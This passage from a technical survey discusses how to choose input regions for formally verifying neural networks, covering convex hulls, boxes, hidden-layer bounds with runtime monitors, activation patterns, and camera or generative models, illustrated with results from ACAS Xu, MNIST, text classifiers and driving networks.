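More data helps very slowly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, draw on a 1988 theorem about points spread uniformly over a ball. In high dimensions, fewer than roughly 2^(d/2) such points are almost certainly all vertices of their convex hull. For d = 784, this threshold is about 10¹¹⁸ points.

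Once the sample exceeds about 2^(d/2) points, at least one of them probably lies inside the hull of the others, although nearly all of them may still lie outside. This doesn't support the further claim by Balestriero and colleagues that a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) reports the sample sizes at which the hull fills most of the volume, which for uniform points is the same as containing most new points. They are about d^(d/2) for a ball and 2.139^d for a cube. These formulas describe the limit of high dimensions, but they indicate the scale. For d = 30, they give about 10²² points for the ball and 8 billion for the cube, compared with 33,000 from 2^(d/2), which strengthens the case against hulls.

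Real data are not uniform, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested images. They used a trained network to turn each image into 512 numbers, picked some of these at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

| Dataset | Training images | Inside, 10 numbers | Inside, 20 numbers | Inside, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
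| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The number of points needed for a convex hull to contain new data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. In another of the paper's experiments, the data lay along a single bent curve, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions that the curve bent through. Hulls can therefore fail on images even if the images lie near a manifold with few dimensions. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional space, adding more variables did not change the number of points needed. The paper's claim that new points almost never fall inside the hull for "any" dataset with more than 100 dimensions is therefore too broad, because many columns of a table may be linear combinations of a few others.

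Test images can also lie far outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports a distance of about 27% of the hull's diameter for CIFAR-10. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds significant extrapolation even when 64 features represent each image. Slightly enlarging the hull would therefore still leave out most new images.

A proof over the hull doesn't apply to images outside it, though networks still classify many of these images correctly.

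### What a wide shape lets in

The min–max box contains at least 97.4% of new digit images on average, but it also contains images of noise. Suppose the valid inputs fill a ball. The ball fills 79% of the box around it in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and about two parts in 10¹⁴ in thirty. In high dimensions, almost all of the box therefore consists of corners with no valid inputs, and a verifier can return a counterexample from any of them.

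Boxes, hulls and ellipsoids are all convex, so they fill any gap between separate groups of data. Suppose a pump runs at either 1,000 to 1,200 or 2,800 to 3,000 revolutions per minute. The hull of the recorded speeds runs from 1,000 to 3,000, and 80% of it lies in the gap. Coverage doesn't reveal this, because including an empty gap doesn't change the share of operating inputs inside the shape. Two intervals would exclude the gap, but the pump has to pass through it when changing from one range to the other. If the log contains only steady running, the gap comes from the data collection, and the network may well receive those speeds.

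### Outliers and rotated axes

The most extreme data points determine a box, a hull or a minimum-volume ellipsoid, so one bad record can change the shape greatly. If the sensor log contains the pair (1, 0), recorded while a sensor was stuck, the hull also contains every point between that pair and the strip. One of these points is (0.75, 0.25), where f = 0, so the property fails.

The engineer could cut off the extremes automatically. If each side of the box sits at the j-th most extreme value instead of the most extreme one, the probability that a new record falls outside the box is at most 2dj/(n + 1), for d inputs and n records. With j = 10, this bound is 1% for five inputs and 10,000 records, but 26% for 784 inputs and 60,000 records, because each of the 1,568 sides can exclude different images. Investigating the extreme records first is safer, because some will be faults but others will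 be rare conditions that the system has to handle.

Rotating the axes can make a box much tighter. For the sensors, the engineer can replace x₁ and x₂ with their average and difference. A box that keeps the average between 0 and 1 and the difference between −0.1 and 0.1 fits the strip closely, and f ≥ 0.4 throughout the box. Casadio and colleagues find suitable axes with singular value decomposition, a matrix calculation that identifies the directions in which the data vary most.

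However, the limit of 2d/(n + 1) may not hold for a rotated box, because every recorded input influences the new axes and 2d points no longer determine the box. The engineer can keep the limit by computing the axes from one part of the data and the box from the rest, with n counting only the records in the second part. Rotation also can't help much with data that lie along a curve, such as the sine and cosine of a heading.

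### One region per class

For a classifier, the postcondition usually names the correct class, so each class needs its own region. If a region also contains valid inputs from another class, proving the property over that region means proving that the network misclassifies those inputs.

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), an early method, searched for regions that each contain a single class. It applied k-means with as many clusters as there were classes, then kept splitting any cluster that contained more than one class. It drew a ball around each final cluster's centre, using the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre as the radius rather than the largest, because the label is less certain near the edge. It then ranked the clusters by density, the number of points divided by this radius.

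The researchers tested one ACAS Xu network by grouping about 2.7 million labelled inputs into 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with only one. They ran the verifier Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each. Reluplex proved that the network gave the expected advisory throughout 18 clusters. For nine others, it ruled out some wrong advisories but ran out of time on the rest. It found counterexamples in six and reached no result for three. These results account for 36 of the 40 clusters.

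The network's developers said that a valid counterexample should have the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network handles correctly. When the researchers held these three values constant, the counterexamples disappeared in two of the six clusters. The developers accepted the counterexamples in the other four clusters as valid but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

The proofs cover less of each cluster than its radius suggests. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with Euclidean distance, which Reluplex can't handle, so they verified a ball defined by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The paper prints the inequality that justifies this step the wrong way round, but it correctly concludes that the L1 ball lies inside the Euclidean ball of the same radius. In five dimensions, the L1 ball fills only about 5% of the Euclidean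 ball's volume. The 40 clusters were also the densest, less than 1% of the total, so the 18 proofs don't show how the network behaves on sparse data.

The same method worked poorly on MNIST. Of 7,553 clusters, 3,029 contained only one image and so had a radius of zero. The verifier found counterexamples in all ten of the densest clusters, although in two of them it could rule out one wrong digit as an output.

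### Regions around sentences

Casadio and colleagues compared shapes for the text classifiers described earlier, which receive each sentence as 30 numbers. Convex hulls took too much computation, because the worst-case number of facets grows as n^⌊d/2⌋, which is about 10⁴⁵ for the 989 medical sentences. Searching over weights on the data points would avoid computing the facets, but a hull in 30 dimensions would probably still miss most new sentences.

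Their algorithm excludes a non-medical sentence from the single large box around all the medical ones by moving one side of the box just past that sentence, choosing the side that cuts off the fewest medical sentences. A slightly reworded version of the excluded sentence may remain inside the box. If the network correctly classifies that version as non-medical, it is a counterexample, so the verifier can't prove the property for the box. Dividing the sentences into clusters helped only a little. With 250 clusters, the verifier ERAN proved the property for 4.08% of the boxes.

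The researchers had more success when they chose the regions by the meaning of the sentences. They generated variants of each sentence, some of them with a language model called Polyjuice, and drew a rotated box around the sentence and its variants. The Polyjuice boxes had about 200 times the average volume of cubes with a half-width of 0.05, yet ERAN proved the property for 50.09% of the boxes and only 5% of the cubes. The boxes and cubes contained about the same share of the test variants (28.74% and 28.49%). The direction in which a region extends therefore mattered more than its size.

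The 28.74% probably overstates how well the boxes would cover independently written questions, because Polyjuice also generated some of the test variants. The coverage formula doesn't help with boxes this small, because it gives 2 × 30/8, which is more than 1, for a box around a sentence and six variants in 30 dimensions.

Training also affected the results. The researchers trained a network on the worst inputs they could find inside the Polyjuice boxes, then compared several verifiers and shapes on that network.

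| Verifier | Shape | Regions verified |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10% |

Replacing boxes with zonotopes nearly doubled the share of regions that CORA verified. But αβ-CROWN verified an even larger share using boxes, so a stronger verifier helped more than a tighter shape. If the unverified boxes contain their proportional share of the variants, the boxes that αβ-CROWN verified contain about 25% of the variants. Some points inside the verified boxes may also correspond to no sentence.

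Results were weaker for a second dataset, which contains questions such as "Are you a robot?". Boxes around word-level variants contained 47.67% of the test variants, but Marabou could verify only 11.69% of the boxes on the original network. Training on the worst inputs in those boxes raised the verified share to 45.12%.

### When operating inputs differ from the sample

The coverage limits assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A box fitted to a thousand sensor readings from a cold winter should miss at most 0.4% of new winter readings (4/1,001), but it could miss every reading on a warm day.

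A weaker guarantee holds if an engineer can bound the difference between the two distributions. If no input is more than w times as likely in operation as in the sample, the expected share of inputs outside the shape grows by at most a factor of w. For w = 5, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. No finite w covers conditions that never occur in the sample, so the engineer has to collect data for them or extend the shape on physical grounds. For the sensors, this could mean extending the strip to the end of the scale, since the errors are no larger in summer.

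The formula also gives too low a limit when records are related. Suppose an engineer fits a box to six flight parameters using 10,000 frames from 100 flights. Counting frames gives a limit of 12/10,001, or about 0.12%, but the sample size is the number of flights, as with the recorded landings. At most 12 flights determine the box, so the probability that a new flight has at least one frame outside it is at most 12/101, or about 12%.

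The share of inputs that fall outside the shape in operation can reveal these problems. For a box fitted to 10,000 independent records of five input variables, the engineer should expect no more than about 10 of the next 10,000 inputs to fall outside. If 200 do, the conditions have probably changed or the records were not independent.

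## Bounding the values inside the network

Boxes and convex hulls fitted to images fail mainly because an image has so many pixels. An engineer can instead fit these shapes to the values at a hidden layer near the output, which may have a few dozen neurons where the image has millions of pixels. These values also tend to follow what the image shows, such as the direction of a road, more closely than single pixels do. The verifier also needs less computation, because it only analyses the layers after that one.

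The two ReLU units in the two-sensor network compute u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and v = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is f = 0.5 − u − v. If real readings differ by at most 0.1, both units stay between 0 and 0.1, so f ≥ 0.3 over that box of hidden values. Any single box of sensor readings that allowed a proof would leave out real readings. The winter log that stops at 0.8 gives the same hidden box, because u and v depend only on the difference between the readings, so the proof also covers the warm-day pair (0.9, 0.9).

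### A proof that depends on a runtime check

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for networks that turn a camera image directly into driving quantities, such as the next point to steer towards. When they let every pixel take any value, the verifier always returned counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture.

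Write the network as f(x) = t(h(x)), where h(x) is the list of values at the chosen layer and t stands for the remaining layers. The engineer runs the network on the training images and records h(x) for each one. The smallest and largest recorded value of each neuron become its bounds. If one neuron's recorded values run from −0.1 to 0.6, for example, that is its permitted range. These bounds, together with any other linear inequalities that the recorded values satisfy, define a polyhedron S. A verifier then tries to prove the postcondition Q for everything that t can output from S. In operation, a monitor compares h(x) with S for every image and raises a warning if any value lies outside. The argument for a single input is:

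1. For every list of values v in S, t(v) satisfies Q.
2. The current input x gives values h(x) that lie in S.
3. Therefore f(x) = t(h(x)) satisfies Q.

The verifier establishes the first premise once, before deployment. The second premise, that an image lands in S, concerns each image separately, and the training images can't guarantee it for a new one. The proof therefore applies only to images that pass the runtime check. Without that check, an engineer has to assume that every image within the operational design domain lands in S.

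The engineer can avoid the check by propagating the full range of pixel values through the early layers to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain h(x) for every possible image. But this set must also contain the values that noise produces, and Cheng and colleagues warn that it may be too loose for a proof.

In terms of inputs, the verified domain is {x : h(x) in S}. The monitor can test membership exactly by running the network, so nobody has to write this set as a formula. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a box of hidden values in a ReLU network, the set is a union of polyhedra. The number of polyhedra can double with each bounded neuron whose range includes both positive and negative values. The set can also extend far from the data. In the sensor example, it is an infinite strip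 that contains (50, 50), although neither sensor can report more than 1.

The coverage limits for fitted boxes also apply to hidden values, but only if the engineer records those values on images that the network didn't train on. Training adjusts the hidden layers to the training images, so the values for new images may spread more widely. Keeping some images out of training and building S from them solves this.

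### Conditions that a classifier has to recognise

Many requirements apply only in certain situations. For example, the network must never suggest steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write such a condition in terms of pixels, so Cheng and colleagues train a small second network, c, using labels from people. The second network reads the hidden values h(x) and returns 1 if the road bends right and 0 otherwise.

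The verifier searches S for values v such that c(v) = 1 and t(v) steers far left. If there are none, the network never steers far left when c classifies the road as bending right and the hidden values are in S. But the requirement is about roads that really bend right, so the argument must also assume that c is correct for every possible image. Cheng and colleagues call this perfect generalisation. They require c to classify all its training images correctly, then assume that it makes no mistakes on other images. No finite test can confirm this, and classifiers with no training errors routinely make errors on new data.

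If c detects a bend on a straight road, the verifier checks more values than it needs to and may return an invalid counterexample, but the proof doesn't cover an image where c misses a bend. Let γ be the probability that an input shows a right bend and c misses it. Cheng and colleagues weaken the claim to a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. They also require the network's output to be safe on any training image that c misses, which an engineer can check by running the network on those images.

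This percentage can mislead, because γ is a share of all inputs. Suppose that 5% of images show a right bend and c misses a tenth of those. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is "99.5%", although the proof leaves out 10% of right bends. A useless c that always returns 0 has γ = 5%. The verifier then finds no counterexample because no values satisfy c(v) = 1, and the resulting "95% guarantee" is vacuous. A more informative figure is the miss rate among right bends,

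γ / P(road bends right),

which the engineer can estimate from labelled images of right bends that played no part in training c.

### The Audi motorway network

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a network that Audi had developed as a backup driving system. The network computes the next waypoint and the car's orientation there. The images show one segment of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and from different lanes.

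They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, provided the runtime check passes. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on at such a bend, and suspected this was mainly due to a limitation of the network itself. The property they proved, like the ACAS Xu property about an intruder directly ahead, rules out only a gross error. The one they could not prove is much closer to what a driver needs, since a car that goes straight on at a bend leaves its lane.

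Separate bounds for each neuron were often too loose because they don't capture how the values vary together, just as a box around the two sensors' readings doesn't. In some cases, Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron's value and that of the next neuron in the layer.

A layer of 84 neurons has 83 such differences, which a monitor can compute in a single array operation. However, neurons in a fully connected layer have no natural order, so two whose values move together may not be neighbours. Bounding the differences between all pairs would include them, but would require 3,486 differences.

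Some conditions could not be recognised from the late layers. A classifier that Cheng and colleagues trained on those layers to detect traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to a network with a small output discarding information that the output doesn't need. An earlier layer might still carry the information, but the verifier would then have to analyse more layers.

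A result like this can also reveal a fault. The network computes its output from the late layer alone, so if that layer contains no information about the neighbouring cars, the output can't respond to them. That is acceptable if the waypoint should depend only on the road, but if the correct waypoint depends on the other cars, the network can't be right in every situation.

### Counterexamples that nobody can inspect

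An engineer can judge whether a counterexample could occur when the precondition is on pixels or table fields. But a counterexample at a hidden layer is a list of neuron values that may not correspond to any input.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, encountered this problem with classifiers that detect toxic text. They built three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted rotated boxes to the last hidden values of 10,000 toxic examples. Only one step remains after that layer. The classifier computes w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d + b from the d hidden values and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the sum. If value i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the smallest possible sum is

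min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

The calculation is exact and needs no search. For all three classifiers and every arrangement of boxes, the smallest score fell below the threshold for "toxic".

Kezins and colleagues call these results safety holes. But the smallest sum occurs at a corner of the box where every value is at its worst end, and real text may never come close to that corner. They state that nobody can convert such a point back into text. The calculation alone therefore can't show whether the classifier is faulty or the box is too wide.

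The boxes were too narrow as well. Llama's single box, fitted to 9,900 toxic examples, contained only 23% of 100 new ones. Dividing the examples among several boxes raised the share to at most 28%. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm more widely, but the number of dimensions may explain much of the low coverage. Llama's last hidden state has 4,096 values, so under the coverage formula a box fitted to 9,900 examples can miss up to 83% of new ones, and the rotation makes even that limit unreliable. A late layer therefore helps only if it has few values compared with the number of recorded inputs.

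For image networks, an engineer can look for a real counterexample by collecting more images or altering existing ones until the unsafe output appears. Cheng and colleagues suggest both methods for conditions that the late layers don't reveal. If the search fails, the engineer still doesn't know whether a real image can produce the hidden counterexample.

### Neural activation patterns

Geng and colleagues record only whether each ReLU neuron is on (has a positive value) or off, rather than bounding its value. A neural activation pattern is a pair (A, D) of disjoint sets of neurons. An input follows the pattern if it turns on every neuron in A and turns off every neuron in D. The remaining neurons can be in either state. The precondition is the set of all inputs that follow the pattern.

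To find a pattern for one class, the engineer runs the network on the training images of that class and computes pₖ, the share of images that turn on neuron k. For a chosen threshold δ above 0.5,

A = {k : pₖ ≥ δ} and D = {k : pₖ ≤ 1 − δ}.

With δ = 1, the pattern contains only neurons that behave identically on every training image of the class. Lowering δ adds neurons, which makes the pattern stricter, so fewer images follow it. With δ = 0.99, each neuron excludes at most 1% of the training images, but a pattern has hundreds of neurons and they may exclude different images, so the whole pattern may cover less than 99% of them.

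The table adds up the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | The same, for digit 1 only | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 84.5% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 40.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 11.1% | 0 |

For digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that if any input in the image space follows the pattern, the network classifies it as a 1. The proof covers 84% of the test images of that digit, compared with 0% for small balls around the training images. The looser δ = 1 pattern would cover 99%, but the property fails for that pattern. Within a distance of 0.2 from one image of a 1, Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern but that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 or 9. Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole input space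 only for digit 1, so the 84% doesn't describe MNIST in general.

They also proved that no input can follow the δ = 0.99 patterns of two different digits. With δ = 1, they could construct an input that followed both patterns for any pair of digits.

Patterns make verification easier because a ReLU neuron with a known state is linear. They can also exclude counterexamples that would make a proof impossible. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST problems from the 2021 verification contest in which a ball around an image was known to contain a counterexample. When they restricted each ball to inputs that follow the δ = 0.99 pattern, the verifier proved all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six at a radius of 0.3. The network still misclassifies the original counterexamples, but they now lie outside the verified domain, so a runtime monitor has to reject them.

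The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. At a radius of 0.12, the verifier succeeded on three of seven problems, each of which required it to rule out only one wrong class. These successes required δ = 0.9, a threshold at which fewer than 8% of the MNIST test images follow their own pattern.

### Smaller patterns and later tools

A pattern may contain neurons that the proof doesn't need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* removes them one at a time, runs the verifier after each removal, and restores the neuron if the proof no longer succeeds. For digits 0, 1 and 4, the patterns shrank from 712–751 neurons to 480–506, and the share of test images that follow them rose from 70–75% to 97–99%. (The starting pattern for digit 1 covers 70% here, compared with 84% in the earlier paper at the same δ.) Removing neurons one at a time took more than 700 verifier runs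 per digit. A variant that uses random sampling needed about 30 runs, and its patterns still covered 93–94% of test images.

A single pattern can still describe a class poorly. The same paper maps the head-on encounters for which ACAS Xu advises a weak left turn. Boxes around three reference points covered 4% of this region, a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, and a reduced pattern covered 32%. About two thirds of the region therefore had no proof. The paper also applies the method to the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier, but no verifier could handle a network of that size.

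Patterns also don't record how large a value is. In the sensor network, the pattern "first unit on, second unit off" includes every pair with x₁ > x₂. The output at one of these pairs, (1, 0), is −0.5, so the property fails on the pattern even though it holds on the hidden box. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* acknowledges that two states per neuron may be too coarse for some proofs and suggests dividing the positive values into several ranges.

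Later tools build on the same idea. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers rules from neurons' states or values, tries to prove them with a verifier, and calculates what share of new data falls in the proved regions. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) translates neuron activity into rules that people can read, such as which words in a sentence are associated with anger. Readable rules would help with the problem of hidden counterexamples, since a domain expert could dispute the rules.

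### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar values

The main objection to all these methods is that hidden layers discard information, so a very unusual input can produce ordinary hidden values. If both sensors fail and report 0, then u = v = 0, just as when two working sensors agree, so the monitor accepts the pair.

A proof about outputs alone still holds. The network computes its output from the hidden values, so f > 0 is true for the failed sensors as well. A positive output is therefore not evidence that the sensors are working.

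A requirement that depends on what the image shows is more vulnerable. Suppose a right bend under snow produces the hidden values of a straight road. The classifier c uses those values and detects no bend, so the proof doesn't cover the image, even though the monitor finds every value in range. If the labelled images contain no snow, the estimate of γ doesn't include such cases either. The runtime check therefore protects the second premise but not the assumption that c is always right.

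*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor for image classifiers. For each class, the monitor clusters the hidden values of correctly classified training images and draws a box around each cluster. It accepts a prediction only if the new image's hidden values lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) formalises such monitors by requiring that every training input falls in some box and that each side of a box lies close to a training value. A box can meet both requirements and still have large corners that are far from any training input.

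Henzinger and colleagues state that if the boxes contain the values of every possible input from the known classes, an input outside the boxes can't belong to the predicted class, but an input inside them may or may not. When the researchers trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then tested them on images from the others, some of those images fell inside the boxes.

One remedy is to monitor several layers and accept an input only if it passes the check in every one. Adding checks can only shrink the verified domain, so it never invalidates a proof. On MNIST, monitoring more layers mainly increased the number of correct warnings, particularly when the network had been trained on few classes. Boxes in four layers also missed fewer unknown images and raised fewer false alarms than a tighter shape that bounded every pair of neurons in one layer. The boxes took 2 seconds and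 the tighter shape took 121 seconds.

Yahiaoui and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. Their monitor counts the bounds an image violates. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar image violates more bounds than an ordinary one, counting ties as half.

| Layers monitored | CIFAR-10, very different images | CIFAR-10, similar images | CIFAR-100, very different images | CIFAR-100, similar images |
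|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| With four earlier layers added | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

Earlier layers helped detect very different images, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on photographs. They barely improved, or even worsened, detection of photographs of unfamiliar objects, which share edges and textures with the training images. Yahiaoui and colleagues measured a graded score rather than an exact membership check, so an engineer can't use these percentages to determine how many unfamiliar images a given polyhedron would accept.

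Henzinger and colleagues also suggest running a second detector of a different kind. In their experiments, they combined the boxes with a threshold on the network's confidence, but no combination was clearly better.

An engineer can measure the remaining risk for a particular network using labelled images from conditions that were absent when S and c were built, such as right bends under snow or at night. The engineer counts how many of these images pass the membership check and how often c misses the bend in those that pass. If many images pass and c misses the bend in them, the engineer can add such images to the training data or detect snow by other means, such as a weather sensor.

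## Image inputs described by a camera model or a generative model

Bounds on hidden values produce counterexamples that nobody can look at. To get counterexamples that are images, an engineer can choose a simple set Z in a space with few dimensions, together with a map g that turns each point of Z into an image. The precondition is then

{g(z) : z in Z},

and the verifier works through Z instead of the space of all images. For the two sensors, z could be the true value s, with Z the interval from 0 to 1 and g(s) = (s, s). This map carries the interval onto the diagonal of the unit square, so the impossible pair (1, 0) never arises. For images, the engineer can derive g from the geometry of a camera or train a generative model to approximate it.

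### A camera above a straight road

Yang and Rinard tested their construction of feasible inputs on a network that estimates a camera's position from a single 32 × 32 greyscale image of a road. The state of the world consists of the camera's sideways offset from the centreline, from −40 to 40 units of about 5 cm each, and its viewing angle, from −60° to 60°. The map g follows a ray from the centre of each pixel into the scene and gives the pixel the brightness of the sky, road surface or painted line that the ray hits.

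Their algorithm, Tiler, bounds the network's error in five steps:

1. Divide the states into small cells.
2. For each cell, find the range of true values, from l to u. For the offset, these are simply the sides of the cell.
3. Compute a box that contains every image the camera can take from the cell.
4. Use a verifier to find a range, from l′ to u′, that contains the network's output for every image in the box.
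5. Bound the error in the cell by max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose a cell covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's estimates for its box lie between 9.2 and 11.0. The worst case is an estimate of 11.0 when the true offset is 10.0, so the error is at most 1.0. Every feasible image comes from some state and every state lies in some cell, so the largest bound over all cells holds for every feasible image. This requires no formula for the set of feasible images. If two camera positions produce the same image, the bound covers the error against both.

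The proof depends on step 3. As the camera moves within a cell, the point where a pixel's ray meets the road sweeps over a small patch. Brightness depends only on the position across the road, so Yang and Rinard need only the patch's leftmost and rightmost points, which they can calculate exactly. Pixel ranges estimated from sample images might not cover an image that falls between two samples, so the bound would no longer be proven.

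With cells of 0.1 units by 0.1°, there were 960,000 boxes. The verifier solved four optimisation problems for each box, which took about 15 hours in total on 40 processors.

| Quantity | Proved bound on the error | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units (about 63 cm) | 9.12 units (about 46 cm) |
| Angle | 7.13° | 4.08° |

For 99% of the states, the proved bound on the offset error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 cm. This percentage counts all states equally, so the network may be that accurate on a different share of the images it receives in operation.

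The proved bounds exceed the sampled errors partly because the boxes contain images that the camera can't take. Step 5 also loosens the bounds somewhat, since even a perfect network gets a bound as wide as the cell. Smaller cells reduce both effects but increase the number of problems to solve. Enlarging the cells beyond a size of 0.2 also increased the total time, because each problem became much harder.

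The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of the six numerical parameters in the landing ODD into 100 intervals would give 10¹² cells, which would take about 1,800 years at the speed above. A classifier also can't get a guarantee for a cell that contains states from two classes, however good the network is.

### What the camera model leaves out

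The road in this model is straight and flat, with a uniform surface and constant lighting. The camera stays at a fixed height and never tilts. The model omits other vehicles, shadows, worn markings, lens blur and sensor noise. Yang and Rinard also trained the network on 130,000 images from the same model, so neither the training nor the proof used photographs.

An image that differs even slightly from the model can fall outside the verified domain. The sky in the model always has a brightness of 0, so each of the 512 pixels in the upper half has only one permitted value. A photograph of an identical road with one slightly bright sky pixel lies outside all 960,000 boxes. The verified domain has no volume, like the ACAS Xu box that fixes the heading at exactly 0.

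Noise is easy to add, because the construction allows each state to produce a set of images. If noise changes each pixel by at most η, the engineer can widen every pixel's range by η and run the verifier again, which gives a looser bound. A shadow changes many pixels by a large amount, so it needs its own state variables, such as its position and darkness, which multiply the number of cells.

An engineer can look for such omissions by taking photographs from known positions and checking each one against the box for its cell. Small violations scattered over the image are probably caused by noise. A block of neighbouring pixels outside their ranges suggests an object or shadow that the model lacks.

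Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether an arbitrary image is feasible, but checking whether it lies in one of the boxes is easy. If it does, the network's output lies in the range the verifier has already computed for that box.

### Learning the map from data

When nobody can model the scene, a generative model trained on recorded images can learn to map a vector of numbers to an image. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training pushes the compressed values towards a standard normal distribution, so decoding random normal numbers produces new images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. VAEs tend to produce blurry images, and GANs tend to produce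 sharp ones but miss some of the variety in the data.

Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed defining robustness over the images from a generative model instead of a finite validation set. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, developed a method called DFV that works with more general properties and existing tools. The engineer trains a VAE on the data, places its decoder g in front of the network f, and asks the verifier to prove

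for all z in [−c, c]^d: Q(f(g(z))),

where d is the number of latent variables and [−c, c]^d is a cube in the latent space. If the verifier finds a counterexample z, the decoder turns it into an image that a person can inspect.

The DFV experiments used 93 generative models and seven tools. Four of the tools search for counterexamples but can't prove that none exist, and the other three are verifiers. In the main experiment, the network classified small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, and there were 20 properties to check, such as "if the network classifies an image as a sneaker, it ranks sandal above shirt". The decoder had only two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 units, with c = 3, so that every verifier could process it.

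A separate, larger VAE reconstructed each counterexample, and the similarity between the image and its reconstructions measured how closely it resembled the data. Counterexamples found without the decoder had a median score below 0.1 and looked like noise or blocks of random grey. Those found with the decoder had a median score above 0.6, and many resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

However, counterexamples found with the decoder tended to score higher than the median real test image. The score therefore seems to reward images that are easy to reconstruct, as a small decoder's smooth images probably are. The results show that the decoder removes noise images, but they don't show that its images are as realistic as photographs.

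None of the verifiers proved a property without the decoder. With it, the verifier nnenum proved 25 "problems", which must include repeated runs because the benchmark has only 20 properties and the researchers ran each tool five times on each. If repeated runs on a property always gave the same outcome, nnenum proved five properties. They hold for the images that a 24-unit decoder can produce from two numbers, and Toledo and colleagues state that further work must establish whether such a model represents the data faithfully.

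### How much of the latent distribution the cube contains

Toledo and colleagues state that a ball of radius c = 5 in d dimensions contains 99.99994% of the distribution, but this figure is the probability that a single normal variable lies within five standard deviations of its mean. If p is the probability that a single variable lies within c standard deviations, the cube [−c, c]^d contains a share p^d of the distribution. The ball's share is the probability that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is at most c², which equals 1 − e^(−c²/2) for d = 2.

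| Latent set | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 3 | 99.73% | 98.89% | About 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Cube with c = 3 | 99.73% | 99.46% | 76% |
| Ball of radius 5 | 99.99994% | 99.9996% | About 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Cube with c = 5 | 99.99994% | 99.9999% | 99.994% |

In 100 dimensions, the squared distance from the centre averages 100, so nearly all random points lie at a distance between 8 and 12, and a ball of radius 5 contains almost none of them. The mistake doesn't invalidate any proof, because the verifiers search the cube, which contains the ball. But a cube that contains 99.99994% of random points in 100 dimensions needs a c of about 5.8.

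Widening the cube causes a different problem. With c = 5 and d = 100, a point chosen uniformly at random from the cube typically lies about 29 from the centre, where the decoder has had practically no training. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) notes that models with normally distributed latent variables can produce garbage at extreme values. A verifier searches for the worst point in the cube, so it can return this garbage as an invalid counterexample. The paper therefore proposes proving that a property holds with high probability over random latent values, rather than for every latent value.

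### How the choice of model changes the result

Toledo and colleagues also varied the size of the cube, using one of the search tools and a decoder with eight latent variables. The tool found 25 counterexamples in 100 runs with c = 0.25 and 95 with c = 1.25. The smaller cube contains about two millionths of the latent distribution and the larger one about 15%. A property can therefore appear to hold mainly because the cube is small. Readers need both c and the number of latent variables, d, to calculate how much of the distribution a cube contains.

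The type of generative model also affects how many properties a search can show to be violated. DroNet is a network that steers a drone from images of 200 × 200 pixels. Researchers tested ten properties, which required it not to turn sharply when it predicted a low probability of collision. They found violations of all ten when the search could use any image, of six when it was limited to images from a VAE, and of two when it was limited to images from a GAN.

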